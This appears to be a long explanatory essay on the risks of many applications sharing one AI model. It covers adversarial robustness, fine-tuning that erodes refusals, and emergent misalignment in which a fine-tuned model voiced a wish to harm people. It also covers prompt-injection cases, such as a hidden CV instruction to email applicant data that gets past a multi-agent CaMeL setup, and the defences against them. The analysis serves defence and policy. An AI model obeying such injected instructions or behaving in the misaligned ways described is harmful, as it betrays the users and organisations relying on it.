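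In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network stays robust to attack when it is adapted to a new task. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and adapted it to the ten categories of CIFAR-10 using only ordinary images. They then attacked it by changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

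| Original network and adaptation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, new top layer | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust network, new top layer | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Robust network, all weights retrained | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| Robust network, all weights retrained with a penalty | 79.4% | 17.6% |

With only a new top layer, the classifier kept most of the original network's robustness, which was 22.8% on its own task. Retraining all the weights gave much better ordinary accuracy but removed nearly all the robustness. The penalty in the last row discouraged training from changing the robust features:

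loss = error on the new task + λ × distance from the original features

A larger λ preserves more robustness but leaves the network less free to learn the new task.

The defence inherited from the shared model was much weaker than a direct one. A network adversarially trained directly on CIFAR-10 scored 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under attack. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust networks were often more accurate than standard ones on ordinary images in new tasks. But in Shafahi and colleagues' tests, robust networks with a new top layer were always less accurate on ordinary images, so builders can't count on that benefit.

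Planted biases also survived more often when researchers retrained only the top layer, so a developer who freezes the shared features is more likely to keep both the defences and the faults of the supplier's model.

### An image encoder made robust once

Many systems that answer questions about images combine a language model with CLIP's image encoder, which their builders leave frozen. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this encoder robust and put it into two such systems, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else.

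Their method trains one copy of the encoder and keeps another unchanged as a reference. It repeats three steps for each training image:

1. The reference encoder computes the features of the original image.
2. A search program looks for the slightly altered image whose features, as computed by the encoder in training, are furthest from the reference features.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce that distance.

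The quantity that training reduces is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, φ₀ is the reference encoder and φ is the encoder in training. The maximum is over every image z whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε. Suppose an image has one feature, with reference value 5, and the worst alteration moves it to 9. The loss is then (9 − 5)², or 16, and training brings the altered image's feature back towards 5.

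The original image is also one of the permitted versions, so a low loss means that ordinary images keep nearly the same features as before. The rest of the system therefore needs no retraining. The method needs no labels and used about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP.

The table shows results when an attacker with full access to the system could change each colour value by up to 4. LLaVA's score is an average over two captioning and two question-answering tests, and classification accuracy is an average over 13 datasets.

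| Encoder | LLaVA, ordinary images | LLaVA, altered images | Classification, ordinary images | Classification, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust, trained with ε = 2 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| Robust, trained with ε = 4 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

This is good evidence for the second premise, since a single change to the encoder made several applications more robust. But even with the most robust encoder, an attack still cut LLaVA's score by more than half.

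The robust encoder was better at stopping attackers from choosing what LLaVA wrote. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA produce particular texts, such as advice to sell stocks or a command to send an email. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the encoder trained at ε = 4. Images altered to fool the original CLIP also had little effect on systems with a robust encoder. But the robust encoders are public, so an attacker can prepare images against them directly, as the attacks in the table did. The limit of ε = 4 was also half of what Hu, Gu and colleagues allowed when they attacked more than 20 applications of CLIP.

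Ordinary accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. With the encoder trained at ε = 4, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but only from 93.2% to 87.1% on photographs of pets. If a supplier made this encoder the default because some customers wanted the defence, the model might lose most of its usefulness for others, such as a customer who estimates poverty from satellite images.

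Later work has put much more effort into the shared part. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model from the AdvXL project that was adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It scored 83.9% on ordinary ImageNet images and 71% under attack with a limit of 4. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that AdvXL encoders did well across many tasks, while encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone carried over poorly. This supports the first premise, because few hospitals or banks could afford training on that scale.

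### Safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning

Suppliers of language models also train them to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model still refuses such requests after a customer fine-tunes it for harmless purposes. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

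| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%. A customer who wants to remove the safeguards can weaken them much further. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction.

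Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent effect in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the last pass, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the one with 4 billion was safer. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion, was less safe on average.

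Some of the apparent harm was also measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions often replied to unsafe prompts with a single letter, and an automatic judge rated many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. This probably doesn't explain the results of Qi and colleagues, who report that their fine-tuned models still wrote high-quality answers. But in their main tests they trained for only one pass through the data, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered later in training.

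The evidence on medical models is mixed too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made several models less safe, including Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, but made UltraMedical safer. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless medical questions weakened a Llama model's refusals. Its remedy, which protects the internal features involved in refusing, preserved much more of the model's safety and kept task performance competitive.

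The hospital can therefore fine-tune a model without losing the supplier's safeguards, but it has to check that they are still there. An organisation that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model needs to make the same check, because organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026).

### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

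In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it expressed a wish to harm people. They called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not happen when the training code was secure or when the training examples presented the flawed code as educational, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

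*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues originally found 20% of answers misaligned on eight questions they had picked after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and compared models fine-tuned on flawed code with models fine-tuned on secure code. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

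The effect usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the task. Stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the models learned about writing flawed code. This requires a builder to save versions of the model during training and test them for unrelated misbehaviour. A company that only wants a better classifier is unlikely to think of doing so.

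Later studies also show large differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though newer models were not always less susceptible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models that showed the effect after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to questions outside those subjects were misaligned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that further fine-tuning on harmless data repaired only part of the damage.

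Accurate referral letters are more like the secure code in these experiments than the flawed code, so the hospital has little reason to expect the effect from its archive. A bank whose old records contain misleading advice to customers may have more reason to expect it.

Teams that only prompt a model can't erase the supplier's training in this way, so the move from fine-tuning to prompting has made the second premise more plausible. But prompts can still affect a model's behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt alone produced misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time.

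### What scale and longer reasoning add

The first premise is that a supplier can spend more on defence, but this helps only if the spending makes the model more robust. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were classification, including spam filtering, and the main attack added a short string of text chosen to change the model's answer.

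Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer tests, which measured how much computation an attack needs.

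Adversarial training worked much better than size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But attackers can spend more too. At each model size, the computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate roughly followed

attacker's computation = k × (defender's computation)ˢ

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would only double what the attacker needed. For larger models, the attacker needed more computation for any given amount of defence. Howe and colleagues therefore think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

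The formula compares how fast the two costs grow, not their totals. In these experiments, the attacker incurred a new cost for every message, while a supplier incurs the cost of adversarial training once and can spread it over all its customers. Consolidation may therefore help the defender more than the value of s suggests. But an attacker who finds one string that works on many messages can also spread the cost.

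The training also did not protect well against attacks of a different form. After models learned to resist attack strings at the end of a message, the larger ones coped fairly well when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

Longer reasoning can make a model more resistant to attacks without any training on them. Zaremba and colleagues let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for different lengths of time before answering. In one test, a web page with the answer to a question also contained planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". On tasks like this, where a successful attack was easy to define, the success rate often fell sharply as reasoning increased, in many cases to near zero. Longer reasoning helped less reliably with requests that might or might not break the rules, because the rules were vague enough for attackers to find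 wordings that fell in a grey area.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but the effect reversed when the attacker had access to the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust. If that holds generally, a supplier's adversarial training could also make longer reasoning more useful to each customer. But the extra reasoning must be paid for on every request, not just once.

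Recent models give some support to the choke-point argument. GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers could get that improvement by changing versions. But the improvement was measured only on the attacks in the tests. Even if a filter blocks every attack on a fixed list, someone who knows how it works may get past it by rewording one of them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that attacks designed to adapt to the defence could defeat twelve recent defences.

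### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach limits what an agent can do even if hostile text fools the model. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Simon Willison's pattern of using two models with different powers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design in detail. Suppose someone at the employer asks an assistant to summarise the new applications and send the summary to Julie, a recruiter.

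1. A planning model reads the request, but none of the applications, and writes a short program: fetch the applications, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a summary, the interpreter passes the applications to a quarantined model, which can return text but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with labels that record where it came from and who may see it.
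5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the employer's rules, which might forbid sending applicants' details outside the company.

If a CV contains a hidden instruction to email all the applications to a stranger, the quarantined model may be misled by it, but the program has no step that sends such an email. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Untrusted text can affect which planned branches the program takes, but it can't add new ones, even if the quarantined model follows every hostile instruction it reads.

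CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model describe a weak applicant as outstanding, and Julie might interview that person. The employer's rules can limit where the summary goes, but they can't ensure that it is true. CaMeL is therefore a better defence against file theft than against instructions hidden in a CV to raise the applicant's score.

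The tracking can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the information flows that the system tracks, and gives two examples that exploit details of CaMeL's programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that CaMeL can't express tasks in which untrusted data must determine the steps. If a manager says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. A user could read it first and give the agent specific instructions, but that removes some of the benefit of having an agent.

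The next click of an agent that operates a computer often depends on what appears on the screen, so such agents seem especially hard to fit into this design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that their tasks depend less on what is on the screen than people might expect. Within three attempts, a CaMeL-style agent completed 11 of 60 tasks with a basic planning prompt, and 35 when the planner had detailed guidance on observing the screen and checking its assumptions before acting.

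The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, each with its own CaMeL protection. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants, and in the applicant database they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model read the whole request as trusted instructions and added a step to email the data.

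The proposed remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with the new method. An attack designed for the weakness still worked against separate protection, so a low benchmark rate isn't enough to show that a system is secure. The new method made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

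CaMeL needs no changes to the underlying model, so the employer could use it with a closed model. But it also doesn't come with the supplier's model, so someone has to build it into the harness and write rules for each application's tools. A company that sells one harness to many employers could do most of that work once, which would make the harness a choke point too. Few organisations seem to have built CaMeL into a harness so far. The security company Sophos writes in an undated article that no version of CaMeL is yet ready for production use.

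## Keeping models different and tracing who depends on them

Even if a supplier defends a shared model well, any flaw it misses is present in every application. The other defence is to keep models different, so that when one is wrong about a person, another may be right.

Useful diversity means having models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases, even if they agree on almost everything else. Models that differ in other ways can still misjudge the same people. A model that differs mainly by making more mistakes adds disagreement but protects people much less.

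### When training again helps

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether decision-makers who have only one dataset between them can still train models that rarely fail the same person. They define the conjunctive error of k models on an input x as

eₖ(x) = 1 if all k models are wrong about x, and 0 otherwise

If k models are each trained on their own independent dataset, and each has a chance q of being wrong about x, the chance that all of them are wrong is qᵏ. With three models and q at 20%, that is 0.8%.

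When the models share a dataset, the result depends on where the errors come from. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. An imaginary table has a row for every seed and a column for every dataset the employers might have collected. A cross marks each combination that produces a model wrong about x, and 20% of the cells have crosses. Retraining on the same data with a new seed corresponds to moving to another row in the same column.

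If the crosses fill whole rows, the seed causes the error. Each column then has crosses in 20% of its cells, so three fresh runs all fail only 0.8% of the time. If the crosses fill whole columns, the data cause the error. The employers then have a 20% chance of holding a bad dataset, on which every run fails.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of the case where fresh seeds help. They call a training method pointwise replicable if, with the seed fixed, two independent datasets lead to the same decision about x with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

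P(all k runs are wrong about x) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three runs, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. A consistent method can produce varied models because, if the choice of dataset hardly affects the decision, most of the remaining variation must come from the seed, which is easy to change. But replicable methods need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants only a few models, and doesn't need replicability for another reason, would do better to train each on separate data.

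### A group missing from the data

Fresh seeds can't supply information that the data lack. If a group of qualified applicants makes up a share p of the population, the chance that N randomly chosen training examples include none of them is

P(group absent) = (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 0.001 and 1,000 shared examples, the group is absent from the data 37% of the time. All the models may then reject its members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified applicants. With 5,000 examples the chance falls to 0.7%, and about every 2,300 further examples cut it by a factor of ten. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, since a model that rejects the whole group is wrong about only one person in a thousand.

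Separate datasets help here mainly because they add data, so for a missing group, the total amount of independent data matters more than the number of models. If ten employers each collect 1,000 examples, the chance that none of them has an example from the group is about 1 in 22,000. If they pool the same 10,000 examples, the chance is identical, but each employer can then learn from about ten examples of the group on average instead of one.

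Employers who can't get more data could split what they have and train a separate model on each half. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that two such models can fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails, in settings where some rule gets every case right. Real data may not allow such a rule. Suppose one model trained on all the data errs on 5% of cases, and two models trained on halves each err on 10%. Both would be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 10% if they erred on the same cases. In this example, splitting the data reduces joint failures only if the two models share fewer than half of their errors.

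A shared foundation model adds another common source of error. If half of the possible foundation models led to a 2% chance of misjudging x after fine-tuning and the other half led to a 38% chance, the average would be 20%. Three applications built on three independently trained foundation models would then all fail on x 0.8% of the time, while three built on the same one would all fail (0.02³ + 0.38³) / 2, or about 2.7%, of the time. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a blind spot that comes from the foundation model.

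These proofs concern models that learn a yes-or-no rule with a fixed right answer, so they don't predict how often prompted language models fail together. A team that only prompts a model can't repeat its training. The team can ask the same question several times, but that helps only with errors that vary between answers.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Accuracy | Money | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
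| Different suppliers | Some applications get a less accurate model | Each model needs its own testing and upkeep | Similar people get different answers from different organisations |
| Separate halves of the data | Each model is less accurate | Little extra | As above |
| One ensemble of many models | Usually better | Every case goes through every model | Everyone gets the same answer, right or wrong |
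| A lottery near the cutoff | Slightly worse | Little extra | Chance separates people with similar scores |

Buying models from different suppliers is the easiest way to add variety, but leading models often give the same wrong answers even when their suppliers differ. An employer should therefore compare candidate models on its own past cases and count the errors they share.

An ensemble combines several models into one, with the advantage that every decision draws on information from all of them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true abilities followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each firm saw a candidate's ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of every firm's estimates, because averaging independent estimates reduces the error. Averaging 25 of them, for instance,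 shrinks the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1. Firms did slightly worse with separate models and worst with one ordinary shared model.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a single system must waste information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build such an ensemble. One hiring algorithm might use a personality test and another the candidate's social media posts. Whoever combined them would have to pay for both, even if the second added little. To include the judgement of every firm's hiring managers, someone would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

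An ensemble of commercial language models is easier to build, because an employer can send each CV to five suppliers. That costs about five times as much per CV, and averaging the scores doesn't remove errors that all five models share. Averaging does limit some attacks, since a hidden instruction that fools only one of the five can raise the average score by at most 20 points out of 100. But if every employer adopts the same ensemble, an applicant whom it misjudges will still be misjudged by all of them.

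A lottery can give some of those applicants another chance without a second model. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose a partial lottery. With 200 applicants for 50 interviews, an employer could invite the top 25 outright, then draw the other 25 from the next 50 people, giving those with higher scores better odds. In simulations with scores on a bell curve, this lowered the expected quality of the people selected by about 2%, and it cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

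The partial lottery also reduced accuracy only slightly on real data. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 to choose which unemployed people should get help, aiming to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% stayed unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered that figure by 0.8%.

They also tried a lottery based on disagreement. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data, gave places to the people all 11 selected, and held a draw for the remaining places among those only some selected. With one kind of model, this put 32% of the places into the draw and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. This is a better use of chance because it randomises decisions that already depended partly on luck.

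However, lotteries near the cutoff do little for people whom a model badly underrates. If ten employers share a ranking but draw separately, someone with a 50% chance in each draw has only a 0.1% chance of getting no interview, but someone ranked 150th out of 200 never enters a draw. Jain and colleagues also tested a lottery among people who were unlike anyone in the training data. That lottery could include someone the model badly underrates, but each entrant had only about a 2% chance of a place.

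Randomising also suits only some decisions. Jain and colleagues reject it for criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant individually rather than allocate a scarce resource. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's diagnoses, because every patient needs a correct one.

### Many weaker models or one strong one

Using several models can make it harder to protect any one of them well, because the money is split among them. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, made this case for operating systems. He argued that one system that experts have locked down is far safer than two that less expert staff have configured. He also thought that two systems offer little variety compared with the hundreds of varieties that make crops resilient. He added that a second system can give attackers another way in, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest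 component.

An invented example shows when he is right. One well-defended model has a 2% chance of being successfully attacked in a year, while five weaker models each have an independent 10% chance.

| | One strong model | Five weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds somewhere | 2% | 41% |
| Chance that attacks succeed everywhere | 2% | 0.001% |
| Expected share of applications affected | 2% | 10% |

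The strong model is much safer if the five weaker models all have access to the same personnel files, because an attacker needs to fool only one of them. But the five weaker models look far better if the danger is that every bank stops working at once.

That second advantage depends on the models failing independently. If a fifth of the successful attacks on the weaker models work on all five, the chance of failure everywhere rises to about 2%, the same as for the strong model. If more than a fifth do, the weaker models are worse by every measure in the table. Some attacks do transfer widely. For example, the image pattern that Huang and colleagues computed from public CLIP-style encoders also worked on encoders they had not used.

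The case for diversity is therefore stronger for ordinary errors than for deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for attacks that work on many models, whereas a noisy recording or an unusual CV isn't designed to make models fail. Diversity also helps more when a person can choose between systems than when the systems protect the same secret.

Organisations can sometimes have both. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that it is sensible to combine one common system with automated diversity, given how attackers react. In software, automated diversity varies the internal details of each copy of a program, such as where it keeps its data in memory, so that an attack built for one copy fails on another. Small random changes to a model's weights might not achieve as much, because attacks can transfer even between separately trained models. A more promising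 combination for the bank would be a well-defended shared model plus a route that doesn't use it, such as in-person identity checks.

### Why repair needs a record of dependence

When someone discovers a flaw in a model, the people who build on it need to know. A supplier can contact its own customers, but one of them may be a software company that sells to thousands of employers. If the model's weights are public, the developer may not know who has downloaded them.

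Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, tried to trace such dependence by hand. They started with PLIP, a model that matches pathology images to text. Its training data included about 32,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge public collection in which the Stanford Internet Observatory later found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. PLIP's developers had not filtered rigorously for such material, so they may have trained on some of it. They also used posts from Twitter, which has since changed its rules on data use.

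Wang and colleagues found four published healthcare models that used PLIP, including one that predicts features of breast tumours. They spent more than 60 hours on the search because they had to read papers and documentation in many formats. The researchers who built these models could have acted responsibly and still learned only later, if at all, that something they relied on had a problem.

The proposed remedy is a provenance record, a file that lists a model's version, its test results, and the models and datasets that went into it. Because software can read these files, it could follow the links from a flawed model and warn the owners of everything built on it. Programmers already have similar tools that check a project's software packages for known security faults. Companies could keep private records that link to the public ones. By late 2024 the public collection held just over 50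 records, enough to demonstrate the format but far too few to serve as a warning system.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps dependence by linking datasets to the models trained on them, and models to the applications that use them. One chain runs from GPT-4 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and then to Microsoft Word. In March 2023 the map had 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, joined by 356 dependencies. It shows hubs such as the Pile, a text collection that developers at many institutions had used for training. A regulator could use these hubs to decide what to examine first.

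The map's gaps matter as much as its contents. Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for things that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as GPT-4's training data. The map also groups closely related models together, so it may not show which applications use the particular version that has a flaw. Someone has to keep it current, and companies have little incentive to help. Even if the map includes each true link with a probability of 80%, it will show a complete chain of three links only about half the time.

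Attackers could also use a public map to see which models are most worth attacking. One compromise would be to publish which model each product uses but give version and settings details only to regulators.

Even a complete map would cover only inherited flaws, and an attack can also work on models with no common ancestor. In the 2025 contest to attack agents, one template succeeded in many scenarios against both a Google model and a Meta model. Someone who reports such an attack only to Google leaves Meta's customers exposed. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for shared reporting of flaws that affect several suppliers. An early public warning helps attackers, but a long private delay leaves builders unable to protect themselves. A reasonable order is to first tell every supplier that may be affected, then builders who can limit the damage, and then the public once a repair or workaround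 exists.

### What EU law requires suppliers to tell developers

The European Union's AI Act includes foundation models in the category "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of July 2026, after recent amendments. The article requires suppliers to keep documentation up to date and make it available to developers who intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these developers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and let them meet their own legal duties. Suppliers can still protect trade secrets.

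The European Commission's *ANNEX XII* page lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence and acceptable uses, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about the training data and their sources. The list omits known flaws and test results, and neither text expressly requires a supplier to warn developers about newly discovered flaws. A supplier that knew its model misread drug doses could therefore complete every item without telling the hospital. The supplier might still breach the broader duty to explain the model's limitations, but the hospital would first have to discover the flaw.

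A voluntary code of practice goes somewhat further. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), suppliers that sign the code must normally answer a developer's request for further necessary information within 14 days. They also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, which could help someone trace a flaw in an older application. According to IBF Solutions' copy of the accompanying *Model Documentation Form*, suppliers should give developers the items meant for them without waiting for a request.

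The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppliers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Developers can now report a supplier that breaks the rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves to the Commission, which promises confidentiality. A small company that depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain.

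Several gaps would make it hard to trace a flaw through a long chain. The duty to inform developers doesn't apply to models with public weights and a free licence unless the law classes them as posing systemic risk, so the builders of many medical models could not rely on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that fine-tunes a model doesn't automatically take on all the original supplier's duties. If the hospital shared its fine-tuned model with other hospitals, they might receive no documentation of the changes.

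Article 53 also protects the developer who integrates the model, not the customer who buys the finished product. If the employer buys screening software, the software company can demand information about the model, but the article doesn't give the employer that right. Article 53 and its Annex XII don't require suppliers to list the applications built on their models, or developers to publish which model they use. A rejected applicant therefore can't use these rules to find out whether the next employer's software relies on the same model.
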